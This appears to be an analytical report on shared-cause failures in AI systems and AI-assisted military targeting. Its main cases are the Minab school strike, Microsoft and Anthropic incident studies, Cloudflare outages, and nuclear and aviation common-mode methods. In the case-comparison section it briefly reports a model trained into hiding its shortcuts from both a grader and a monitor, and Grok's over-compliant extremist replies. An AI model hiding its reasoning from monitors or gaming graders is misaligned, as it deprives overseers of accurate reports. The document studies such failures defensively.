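US forces had added several protections for civilians in recent years. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the use of multiple intelligence sources, teams that advise on the civilian environment, and confirmation before approval that a target is a lawful military objective. The Pentagon had expanded its civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021.

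Hegseth then dismantled most of these teams. Staff fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team shrank from ten to one. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine without being mandatory. Officials involved in the investigation blamed both the cuts and a decision not to include the teams in planning.

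At 15 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take one person 250 hours, or ten people 25 hours each. The one person left could not have reviewed the whole list in the time available, even if planners had wanted a full review.

It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school, but it would have had a better chance than most other checks because these teams map civilian life around a site. Even a reviewer who accepted that the building belonged to the base would have had reason to look at what was next to it.

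### What Maven did, and what staff expected of it

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data feeds so that staff can plan strikes in one program. Commanders can have it list targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system and summarised documents for its users. The New York Times reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets.

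The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. With Maven, staff finished in minutes much of the list preparation that used to take hours. In March, Pentagon investigators were trying to find out why the intelligence was outdated and whether anyone had double-checked it, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*.

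Officials have given different accounts of how far the technology was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. In September, officials involved in the investigation said that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this.

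Palantir says it is not responsible for the data that go into Maven or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, the Los Angeles Times reported. The company also says that nothing shows its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of what such tools do often comes to differ from what the contract says.

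These positions conflict less than they seem to. Nothing made public shows that Maven malfunctioned or gave the school its military label, which was years older than the war, so Palantir's defence and the March officials' view are convincing on that point. But software that works as designed can still contribute to an accident if its users believe it performs a check that it doesn't. The September officials were describing that belief. They could also draw on several more months of investigation, although they too were anonymous and said they could share only limited information.

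In 2026, some staff apparently trusted a program to verify sites, but people made the same kind of assumption long before Maven. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, working partly from outdated maps, had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was spread thin.

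The accounts from July and September are hard to reconcile. If the databases displayed warnings about old records, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to flag the same problem. The warnings may not have carried over into Maven, or commanders may have seen them while the staff who prepared the targets did not. Better integration would address warnings lost between the systems, but if commanders saw the warnings and set them aside, the remedy is a rule they cannot override so easily.

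Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI, including Maven, had been used to identify the school as a target. The unreleased report may contain the answer. The AI Incident Database lists the strike as *Incident 1492* and describes an AI targeting system as "reportedly implicated".

### Many checks, one record

The table lists the main opportunities to catch the error. The middle column is partly inference, because the military has not published what each reviewer saw.

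| Check | Information it depends on | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation in Maven | The database record, among other feeds | The site was recommended for the first day |
| Legal review | The site's listed function | Unknown |
| No-strike list | The same database as the target list | Unknown whether the school was on it |
| Senior officer's approval | The record and the warning about its age | Commanders approved the target |
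| Computer comparison of old and new images | Satellite images | Unknown whether anyone requested it |
| Analyst's look at the site in 2019 | Satellite images | The remark stayed in a separate tool |
| Civilian-harm review | A map of civilian life near the site | It did not take place |

The upper rows come close to a common-mode failure. A lawyer, a planner and a commander are not independent safeguards if they all start from the same record. If that record lists a Guard facility, each can do the job properly and still approve a strike on a school. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the list, but that happens only if someone has already corrected the label. The record was the coupling factor, and by the count He and Yu propose for reviewers who share evidence, one fault could be enough to determine the decision.

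The no-strike list is meant to protect sites such as schools, but it may not catch a mistake in the target list because the two are not clearly independent. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, describes MIDB as the national database for both. If staff had entered the building only as a military facility, the same error that made it a target would also have kept it off the no-strike list.

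The computer comparison of images used better evidence but depended on human review. According to Albergotti, reviewers look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and normally request the comparison only if they notice an anomaly. The software is good at finding changes that people miss, but it normally doesn't run if the reviewers notice nothing.

The remaining opportunities to catch the error, the analyst's remark and the civilian-harm review, did not rely on the database's label. The remark failed because two systems were not connected, and the review failed because of staff cuts and a planning decision. The strike therefore involved both a shared cause and latent faults that happened to coincide. The wrong label had done no visible harm for about a decade before the order to attack triggered the failure.

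Of these faults, the outdated record probably mattered most, because correcting it would almost certainly have saved the school. It is uncertain whether a civilian-harm review or more time would have done so, since staff had already reviewed the building several times in years when no war was imminent and had left the label unchanged. The rush removed the last chances to find the error but doesn't explain why it survived until 2026. Investigators would learn more about how dangerous such records are by rechecking how many of the first day's other targets had changed use.

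Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. In June the Pentagon also introduced a project that uses AI agents for something like automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps. A program that only rereads the military's own file might find nothing wrong with the Minab record, while one that also searches public maps and websites could find the school. Its warning would help only if commanders did not set it aside, as they reportedly did with warnings in February.

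## How often AI failures trace to data, integration or configuration

The failures at Minab, Cloudflare and Anthropic became public because they did a lot of harm or because a company chose to explain them. They show how such failures happen but not how often. Several groups of researchers have counted incidents and traced many of them to causes outside the model. The share depends heavily on which incidents they included and how they assigned a cause to each.

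### An early count at Google

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. It classified them by whether they were specific to machine learning and whether they arose because the pipeline was a distributed system, with its work spread over many machines. Most were not specific to machine learning. In a talk titled *Demystifying ML in Production*, their colleague McGlohon (2021) reported that 30% of the outages were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems, so at least 30% were neither. The usual causes were releases that nobody had validated properly, overload, and unexpected interactions between systems.

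The review covers one pipeline at one company, before the era of chatbots. Outages "inherent to machine learning" might also include those caused by bad training data, not only by faults in the model.

### Incidents inside Microsoft

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for business customers and keeps a detailed log of incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the log from June 2020 to February 2024. To study causes, the researchers read only severe incidents with a detailed explanation and gave each a single cause label.

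| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty graphics chips produce gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | A program ignores an error and keeps an invalid model in service |
| Customer's use of the service | 14.1% | A customer's badly constructed queries overload a processor |
| Operating error | 12.7% | Staff use expired credentials |

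The share due to data, integration or configuration depends on which causes are counted. Configuration alone accounts for about a quarter. Adding data-checking bugs (6.7%) and bugs that span several systems (6.3%) brings the share to 37.5%, and adding operating errors brings it to about half.

None of the five categories covers errors caused by a weak model. If a chatbot invents a court case while its software is working, nobody is likely to open an incident ticket. These figures are therefore shares of service incidents, and configuration could account for a far smaller share of all bad AI output.

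The study has other weaknesses. Microsoft did not allow Chen and colleagues to publish the number of incidents. They labelled the incidents in several rounds and kept the labels from the round with the most agreement, which makes the labels look more reliable than they probably are.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents, also at Microsoft, from April to June 2025. They attributed 60% to the inference engine (the program that runs the model on the chips), 20% to infrastructure, 16% to model configuration and 4% to operations. But about a quarter of the infrastructure incidents came from misconfigured deployment templates. Counting those as configuration failures raises the configuration share to about 33 of 156, or 21%. This is close to the earlier study's 24.5%, but the categories differ so much that the agreement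 may be a coincidence.

Two-fifths of the incidents in the inference-engine category are timeouts, a label that records the symptom but not the cause. Engineers reduced timeouts partly by changing how the service sent long answers and by limiting how much work could queue up, so someone else might have labelled many of these incidents as configuration. If all the timeouts were counted that way, configuration's share would rise from 21% to about 45%.

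### Outages that customers can see

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) uses everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published on their status pages up to August 2024. Only about 6% of the incident reports came with a postmortem, so the study contains little about causes. But it shows which services had outages on the same day, which is rare evidence about shared failures.

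A company that used Anthropic's API and kept the Claude chatbot as a backup would have seen outages in both on 24 of the 25 days when the API had one. With ChatGPT as the backup, this would have happened on 5 days. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between providers and sensibly suggest using one as a backup for another. However, ChatGPT had outages on 20% of the days when Anthropic's API did, compared with only about 11% of all days. The numbers are too small to establish either a link or independence, and both companies had more incidents on weekdays, which would produce some overlap without any shared cause.

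One of the study's headline figures is that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while 8% of OpenAI's incidents affected all four of its services. The 72% is probably too high, because it represents 168 incidents and the dataset has only 141 reports from Anthropic. The study probably counted each incident that affected three services three times. Correcting for this gives roughly 54% for Anthropic and 3% for OpenAI, so the contrast between the companies remains.

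More recent counts cover more services. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. The number of outages depends greatly on how an outage is defined. For the 17 companies in the registry that make large general-purpose models, 5,291 status reports cover 3,085 separate incidents, of which 709 disrupted developers' work for between an hour and a day.

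ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports a count of disruption days by the measurement company Ookla, based on user complaints. Ookla defines a disruption day as one on which a service receives more than ten times its own median number of complaints. Across four AI apps, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. If Ookla took the median over the whole period, growth in the number of users would account for part of the rise. The count does not identify what caused the failures.

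### Eleven days with a bad search index

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is the most direct study of failures between components. It begins with an assistant that answers questions from a collection of documents. A retriever turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and searches an index for the documents with the most similar embeddings. A language model then writes an answer from those documents.

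A rebuild of the index changed how the software normalised the embeddings, which usually means scaling every list of numbers to the same length. Such a change can alter which document ranks first. Suppose the question's embedding is (1, 0), document A's is (0.8, 0.6) and document B's is (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, so A scores 0.8 and ranks above B, which scores 0.6. If the rebuild stores B at twice its length, as (1.2, 1.6), B scores 1.2 and overtakes A, although its meaning has not changed.

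(Paul and Nandy say that the change shifted the cosine similarities. True cosine similarity divides by the lengths and would still put A first. Their account therefore fits this mechanism only if the software skipped the division, a common shortcut when all lengths are supposed to be 1. Otherwise "normalisation" must mean something else.)

After the rebuild, 40% of the documents that the retriever returned were irrelevant, and the model wrote confident wrong answers from them. The system's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59. F1 combines precision P, the share of what a system returns that is correct, with recall R, the share of the correct material that it returns:

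$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If precision and recall are equal, F1 equals both, so the drop is like going from 82% right to 59% right. Nobody noticed for eleven days because the retriever still returned documents, the model still wrote fluent text, and every health check passed. Each check measured only one component's speed, error rate or availability. Calculating F1 requires questions with known answers, so someone must have had a test set at some point. Running it after the rebuild would presumably have exposed the fault the same day.

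#### The 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy give no source for this example and don't say whether it is one of the 150 incidents they analysed. Of those, 97 come from postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from companies that remain anonymous. Two researchers sorted them by the boundary between components at which each failure began:

- **Retrieval**, such as an outdated index: 38 incidents (25%)
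- **Generation**, such as invented facts or output in the wrong format: 31 (21%)
- **Tools**, such as a slow outside service that holds up everything else: 29 (19%)
- **Orchestration**, the software that decides which component runs next: 28 (19%)
- **Integration**, such as data that changes type between two programs: 24 (16%)

The study included only incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components, so these figures do not show that most AI failures occur between components. It also left out cloud outages unless the system's design had made them worse.

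Its figures on silent degradation are more useful. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. These failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt an index with a new embedding model while the system still used the old model to embed questions. The assistant answered from irrelevant documents for nine days until a user complained.

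Outsiders cannot check the 53 anonymous incidents, and the paper's account of at least one incident has a technical problem. Paul and Nandy write that a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between Python and TypeScript programs, which made a test for exact equality fail and 23% of the results disappear. But those two numbers are identical in the 64-bit format that both languages normally use for fractions, so the test would have succeeded. The real fault may have been slightly different, but nobody can find out without the original report. Paul and Nandy also acknowledge that the anonymous incidents come from only a few organisations, and that the public ones over-represent two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex.

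People who download open models and run them themselves have similar trouble. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers 705 failures that such users reported, and traces the main difficulties to the software environment, configuration and deployment rather than the models. Paul and Nandy cite its figure for environment and infrastructure as 45.7%. These users have to install everything themselves, so they probably have more faults of this kind than customers of a finished service.

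### How practitioners look for the fault

Interviews can show how people trace a bad result to its origin, which these tallies of causes mostly leave out. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues published an interview study of "data cascades", in which a problem in the data causes further problems downstream. Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, describe such cascades as pervasive and silent, and say the symptom usually appears several steps from the cause. Their paper proposes a design for repair software and does not count cascades itself.

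*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports interviews in which engineers said that running models was harder to automate than building them, contrary to what the interviewers had expected. Keeping a model working took whole teams a lot of manual effort, with on-call rotations and hand-written rules.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines what such teams measure. It draws on seven group sessions with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial and industrial technology, and online retail. Participants described real incidents and how they had investigated them.

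| What the team records | Sessions that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Statistics on the model's predictions | 6 of 7 |
| Statistics on the model's inputs, such as missing values | 5 of 7 |
| A map of which data feeds which (data lineage) | 2 of 7 |
| How recently a table of input data changed | 1 of 7 |

Most of the teams could therefore see that predictions or inputs had changed, but few had a map for tracing the change to its source. The measurement that would have exposed the online shop's outdated refund policy came up in only one session. Teams may record more than they mentioned in about an hour of discussion, but people who volunteer for a study of monitoring probably take more interest in it than most. Leest and colleagues also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only ones they had built themselves.

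### What the counts leave out

#### Combinations of causes

The two Microsoft studies gave each incident one cause, so their figures don't show how often causes combined. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 30 result from a wrong setting alone, 30 from a code bug alone, and 40 happen only when both are present. A researcher who files the 40 under code bugs will report that configuration caused 30% of the incidents. But correct settings would have prevented 70 of the 100 incidents, and correct code would also have prevented 70. Unlike single-cause shares, which must total 100%, the shares that each fix would have prevented can total much more, because an incident that needs both faults counts toward both fixes.

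The label also depends on the rule for choosing among an incident's causes. Chen and colleagues used the most prominent cause, and Ranganathan and colleagues used the one mentioned first in the incident summary. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 might count as a code bug under the first rule, because a program crashed on an oversized file, and as a configuration failure under the second, because the account starts with a change to database permissions.

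Paul and Nandy's categories have a similar problem. They count 12 incidents as generation failures because the model invented facts when it received poor documents. Counting those 12 as retrieval failures would raise retrieval's share from 25% to 33% and cut generation's from 21% to 13%.

#### Failures that nobody logged

Incident logs probably undercount silent failures. All 156 incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' study have an HTTP error code, which a web server returns when a request fails. The study would therefore have left out a fault like the stray Thai characters in Claude's answers, which arrived in apparently successful replies. In Chen and colleagues' sample, only 10.7% of the incidents showed up mainly as poor answers. People, not automatic monitors, discovered 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of that gap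 may exist because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

Differences in detection rates distort the count. Suppose half of all failures are silent, and staff log 95% of the loud ones but only 20% of the silent ones. Out of 100 failures, the log will contain on average 47.5 loud and 10 silent ones, so silent failures will appear to make up 17% of the total instead of 50%.

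#### Redundant parts that failed together

None of these studies systematically records how many redundant parts failed in each incident. Ranganathan and colleagues report that 150 of their 156 incidents affected a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach a model, and take this as a sign of effective containment. But several copies of a model may serve one endpoint, so the figure doesn't show whether one or all of them failed. Without records like those in the international nuclear database, nobody can estimate β, the fraction of failures that are shared, for AI services.

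A provider's own log also does not record failures that its customers share. Wu combined the outage registry with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which automated programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour disruption to AI coding services, an estimated one-third fewer accounts released new trading programs, while programs already running traded as usual. The provider's log would show one outage, even though many developers had slowed down at once.

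## What the cases share, where they differ, and which defences work

Most incident counts record one cause per incident, so they cannot show which faults had to occur together. The six cases here contain enough detail to compare, but they are far too few for statistics, and they became public because they did unusual harm or because a company chose to explain them.

| Case | Latent faults | Trigger | Coupling factor | Time to detection | What revealed the fault |
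|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2025 | A query that named no database; no check on the file; code that crashed on a large file | A change to database permissions | One file, sent automatically to every machine | 3 minutes to the first alarm, over 2 hours to the cause | Server errors |
| Claude, 2025 | A compiler bug behind a workaround (third fault only) | Separate changes on 5, 25 and 26 August | None known | 8 and 9 days for two faults, up to 30 for the misrouting | Users' complaints |
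| Claude Code, 2026 | Tests that missed idle sessions; prompt lines that combined badly | Three product changes in March and April | One harness for all users | 34, 15 and 4 days until the repair | Users' complaints, then removing prompt lines one by one |
| Grok, 2025 | Discarded instructions; an over-compliant model; no effective filter | A code update | One set of instructions for every reply | Overnight; 16 hours until shutdown | The public replies |
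| Training penalty, 2026 | A penalty that also covered the model's reasoning | Training under that setting | Reasoning that both grader and monitor read | Not published | Traces of shortcuts in the solutions |
| Minab, 2026 | An outdated label; a remark in a separate tool; a reduced civilian-harm team | The order to attack | One database record behind several reviews | About ten years | The strike |

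For Minab, the time starts when the building's use changed. The Hindustan Times reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible.

### Shared causes, coincidences and overlaps

The training penalty is the purest case of a shared cause because it required no second fault. One wrong setting trained the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, which misled both the grader and the monitor.

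In the Cloudflare, Grok and Minab cases, a shared cause did damage only because it coincided with other faults. The shared cause was a file at Cloudflare, a set of instructions for Grok and a database record for Minab, and each reached many parts of its system. If Cloudflare's proxies had ignored the oversized file, it would still have reached the same machines but harmed almost nobody.

The two Anthropic episodes are mostly overlaps, since each consisted of three faults that could have occurred alone. Each also contains one real coincidence. The compiler bug took effect only once the workaround was removed, and the length limit did harm in combination with other lines of the prompt.

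Overlaps like these need no special explanation. Surfing Complexity calculates that if twelve accidents fall at random in a year of twelve equal months, the chance that every month gets exactly one is 12!/12¹², or about 1 in 18,600, so at least one month will almost certainly have more than one. The calculation assumes that accidents are independent, which is doubtful for changes that one company releases to the same servers a day apart. Still, three faults in one summer are weak evidence that they are connected.

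Faults that overlap purely by chance can still do harm, because one masks another. In both postmortems, Anthropic describes the combined symptoms as inconsistent degradation, which did not point engineers to any particular change.

### Patterns, and the cases that break them

In four of the six cases, the trigger was maintenance or a modest product change, and several of these changes were improvements. Cloudflare wanted to contain bad database queries, and Anthropic's new sampling code fixed a real rounding fault. Each routine change carries little risk, but there are many of them. Cloudflare reports that Workers, its service for running customers' programs, went through its deployment process more than 50 times in one week. At that pace, if one change in 10,000 caused an outage, outages would occur about every four years, and no reviewer could be expected to pick out the bad change beforehand.

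Minab is an exception to the pattern because the building changed while its database record stayed the same. A procedure that examines every change to a system will never examine a record nobody has edited, so old data needs its own schedule of checks. The training penalty is also an exception, because the damage built up gradually as training continued.

Unwritten assumptions are almost as common. Whoever wrote Cloudflare's query assumed that only one database would ever be visible. Anthropic's engineers assumed that their workaround did only one thing, and some military staff assumed that Maven would flag old intelligence. Cloudflare later blamed its November and December outages on "code that assumed inputs would always be valid". But an investigator can find an unstated assumption behind almost any failure, and working systems contain many of them too.

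Writing the assumption down doesn't always prevent a failure. Anthropic measured the effect of medium effort, judged it acceptable and explained the change to users inside the product. The military's databases contained explicit warnings about old records. Cloudflare's code set a limit of 200 features, and the program crashed when that limit was exceeded.

The checks shared the fault in fewer cases than one might expect. They did so in the training penalty case and the Minab reviews, and partly in the Claude Code case, where employees' everyday use and their attempts to reproduce the bug both took place under internal conditions that hid it. They did not in the Cloudflare case, where the alarm worked. In the 2025 Claude case, the evaluations were mostly too insensitive. InfoQ (2026) likewise calls Claude Code's evaluation suite too narrow to detect a 3% drop.

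A larger test can detect smaller drops in performance. If a coding agent normally solves 70% of its tasks, detecting a drop of 3 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 1,900 tasks for each version. But making a test larger does not help if the test shares the system's fault. If an online shop writes a million test questions from last year's refund policy, an assistant that quotes last year's policy will pass them all.

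### How engineers search for shared causes in advance

Nuclear engineers look for shared causes before two pumps have failed together. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide, describes two matrices for this. The rows of a cause-defence matrix list the causes of component failure, the columns list the plant's defences, and each cell records how strongly the defence acts on that cause. A coupling-defence matrix does the same for the factors that let one cause reach several components. Researchers working for the NRC developed the approach because earlier methods did not systematically account for an individual plant's defences.

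Water in a shared fuel supply can stop both of a plant's emergency diesel generators. Draining the water regularly defends against the cause, and giving each generator its own tank defends against the coupling. The same distinction applies to maintenance mistakes. Better instructions make a mistake less likely. Servicing the generators two weeks apart, with a test after each service, doesn't change how likely the mistake is, but it reveals the mistake on the first generator before anyone repeats it on the second. Staged software rollouts rely on the same reasoning.

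In the beta-factor model, a defence against the cause lowers Q, the probability that a unit fails, and a defence against the coupling lowers β, the fraction of failures that the units share. The shared part of the risk is βQ, so halving either β or Q halves that risk. Lowering Q also makes each unit more reliable. Lowering β can take very little effort, however, since servicing the generators in different weeks may only require a change of schedule.

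Aircraft engineers start from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the events that could produce it. Where an accident requires two failures at once, the tree has an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, according to *Methodology for the Common Mode Analysis* (2007), the calculated accident probabilities are lower than the real ones.

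Treating failures as independent can cause a large error at the reliability aviation demands, where a catastrophic failure may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Suppose two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both computers fail together once in ten billion hours, well within the limit. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both computers, these shared failures alone occur once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows. To meet the limit, fewer than about one failure in 11,000 can be shared.

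ARP4761A is the civil aviation industry's recommended practice for safety assessment, which the standards body SAE International last revised in December 2023. Its common mode analysis examines the AND gates and requires evidence for each claim of independence. The analysts ask whether the two parts run the same software, contain components from the same bad batch, or share another dependency. Two companion analyses cover hazards to parts in the same location, such as a burst pipe that sprays everything in one compartment, and outside events, such as a bird strike. These analyses produce independence requirements that the designers have to meet.

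The traditional procedure is cumbersome, and engineers have begun to write software that derives the requirements from a model of the aircraft. The number of accidents the analysis prevents is also hard to measure, because nobody builds the same airliner without it for comparison. Applying the analysis to AI is harder still, because an aircraft's design stays fairly stable for years, while a company may change a system prompt several times a month, and any of those changes can make the analysis out of date.

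### Applying the method to a customer-service assistant

In another version of the online shop example, the assistant uses two models from different companies. One answers customers and the other reviews each answer before it goes out. Both search the same document index and receive the same system prompt, and the shop approved both using the same evaluation set. Searching for shared causes of failure takes five steps.

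1. **Describe the failure and find the AND gates.** A wrong refund term reaches a customer if the first model writes it and the reviewer passes it. If the first model is wrong about 2% of the time and the reviewer misses 5% of errors, independence implies that one answer in 1,000 is wrong and gets through.
2. **List what the parts on either side of the gate have in common.** Here that means the index, the prompt and the evaluation set. The search usually turns up more, such as the tool that releases updates to both models.
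3. **Imagine one specific fault in each shared item.** The question is whether both models would go wrong in the same direction.
4. **Name a defence against the cause and another against the coupling.**
5. **Put the fault into a test copy and see which check reacts.**

Steps 2 to 4 produce a small version of the nuclear engineers' grids.

| Shared item | Imagined fault | What both models do | Defence against the cause | Defence against the coupling |
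|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document index | The nightly job stops and the old policy stays | The first states the old term and the reviewer confirms it | An alarm when the index is more than a day old | The reviewer reads the policy from the shop's own policy database |
| System prompt | A new line tells the models to trust what customers say | The first accepts a false purchase date and so does the reviewer | A test of the whole prompt with and without the line | A separate prompt that tells the reviewer to check the order record |
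| Evaluation set | It has no questions about gift cards | Both go into service without a test on that subject | New questions taken from real conversations | A second set for the reviewer, written by the staff who handle complaints |

The evaluation set differs from the other two items because a gap in it lets a weakness in both models go unnoticed but does not cause the weakness.

A rough estimate shows which defences to build first. Suppose the indexing job fails once a year, just after a policy change, and staff take five days to notice. If 40 customers a day ask about the changed rule, about 200 get a wrong answer. An alarm that shortens the delay to one day reduces that number to 40. If the reviewer instead checks answers against a separate source and catches 90% of the errors, the number falls to 20. With both defences, it falls to four. The separate source would also help staff notice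 a problem with the index, because the reviewer would suddenly reject more answers.

In the fifth step, the shop loads last year's policy into a copy of the index and asks about refunds. If the reviewer approves the answers and the evaluation passes, the one-in-1,000 figure can't be relied on for this fault. The shop can then add the defences and repeat the test.

Separating the index from the policy database doesn't help when the mistake is in the policy itself. If an employee types 13 days instead of 30, both will contain the error, so a second employee has to read the policy. The shop also can't see inside the two models. Models from different companies often make the same errors, so the reviewing model may miss more of the first model's mistakes than the shop would expect from its average score.

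### What each defence would have stopped

Staged rollout would have helped most at Cloudflare. If engineers had sent each feature file to 1% of the machines and waited ten minutes before sending it to the rest, the November fault would have done no more damage than a six-second outage of the whole network, instead of one lasting up to three hours. The drawback is that bot detection would have used features at least ten minutes older, and a new file normally appeared every five minutes.

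Before the outage of 5 December, the company released a new memory limit gradually, which exposed an incompatible testing tool without harming anyone. It then turned the tool off with a setting that took effect instantly, and this caused the outage. One pair of changes proves little, but it is more direct evidence for gradual release than the company's assurance that the new system would have prevented both outages.

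Cloudflare built that system as part of a programme that took more than two quarters. The company says its teams could release settings gradually before, but that doing so took each team so much effort that it was done inconsistently. For some services, changes now reach customers on the free plan first, so those customers bear more of the risk. Gradual release would also have reduced the number of Grok's extremist replies if someone had noticed the first ones. It failed for Claude in 2025, when the small test groups showed nothing unusual, and it has no obvious equivalent for a target record that is already years old.

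Validating internally generated files takes less effort. A rule that rejects a file with duplicate features, or with far more rows than the previous one, would have stopped Cloudflare's file before it left the database system. Few teams seem to keep the necessary measurements. Participants in only two of Leest and colleagues' seven group sessions mentioned recording measurements such as row counts and missing values in source tables. Limits on the model's inputs, such as requiring a user's age to be between 18 and 100, also came up in two sessions. Someone has to keep these limits current, or the system will eventually reject a good file. These checks also cannot detect information that is plausible but wrong, such as an old refund policy with the right length and format.

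Typed interfaces specify what kind of data one program may pass to another and reject everything else. The December outage is a good example of their benefit, because it spared the proxy written in Rust, a strongly typed language, but the November crash happened in Rust too.

Ordinary types would have prevented few of the six main failures. Duplicate features have the same type as useful ones, Grok's discarded instructions were text like any other, and the Minab record contained a valid code. Types that describe the meaning of the data could prevent more. If Google's training software had given reasoning and final answers different types, and its graders had accepted only answers, the misapplied penalty might well have produced an error message before training began. But programmers would have to define such types and use them consistently, which is slow work in research code that changes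 every day.

Continuous evaluation sends test questions with known answers through the live product. Anthropic promised it in September 2025 to catch faults like the load-balancing error, and it would probably have caught that one. But in spring 2026 Anthropic reported that its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems in Claude Code. The tests have to pass through the same harness as customers' work and include awkward conditions, such as a session that has been idle for an hour. They can also be expensive. A company that offers five models on three kinds of chip needs to run about 28,500 tasks a day to detect a 3-point drop in each combination.

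Some products have no known answers to test against. Leest and colleagues found that a system's own actions can hide the outcome its operators need to see. For example, a shop that blocks a visitor as a bot never learns whether that visitor would have bought something.

#### Evidence, its history and the power to stop

Diverse evidence is the defence that best fits the two cases in which checks shared a source. A search of the finished code for signs of shortcuts did not depend on the model's reasoning, and a public map did not depend on the military's label for the Minab school. The measured support is thin because the main figures come from He and Yu's simulation and largely follow from its settings. Separate sources also disagree more often, and someone has to resolve the disagreements. In war, an opponent may also falsify public sources, for instance by marking a barracks as a school,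 so a public map is a reason to check again but not proof.

Provenance records show where a piece of data came from and when someone last checked it. They would have helped with the complaints about Claude in 2025, which Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect with its recent changes. If each complaint had included the server and software version that produced the answer, complaints about short requests might have clustered on the long-context servers within days.

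At Minab, provenance records existed but failed. Aydogan reports that one source told CNN, "It was obviously old info". A warning informs the person who approves a target but does not stop them. A stricter rule would make a record expire, so that nobody could approve the target until someone had checked it again. This would have slowed the attack.

Even an expiry date might not have saved the school, because repeated reviews had left the label unchanged, according to the Los Angeles Times. Each new check has to start from recent evidence about the site, with the old label hidden if possible.

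Off switches limit damage only after someone has found the fault. At Cloudflare, engineers needed 53 minutes to restore most traffic after concluding that the feature file was the cause. A switch for the bot module could have saved most of that time, but it would not have shortened the search for the cause, which took more than two hours. xAI's switch worked, but staff used it only after most of the 16 hours had passed. An automatic switch would be faster, but it needs a signal to react to, so it offers little protection against a silent fault.

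### The workshop study's effect sizes

Paul and Nandy report an effect for each of five defences in their workshop study of 150 incidents. This is the only broad set of measurements.

| Defence | What it does | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Typed interfaces | Reject the wrong kind of data between components | 92% fewer boundary failures |
| Circuit breakers | Stop calling a component that keeps failing | 89% less spread of failures |
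| Semantic validators | Check whether the data passed on makes sense | 81% of silent degradation between components caught |
| Output quality gates | Check answers before users see them | 73% of silent degradation caught before it reaches users |
| Component isolation | Keeps one component's failure away from others | 64% smaller reach |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The 92% for typed interfaces refers to errors prevented at boundaries, while the 73% for quality gates refers to wrong answers detected. A circuit breaker may be excellent at containing a crash but useless against an outdated index.

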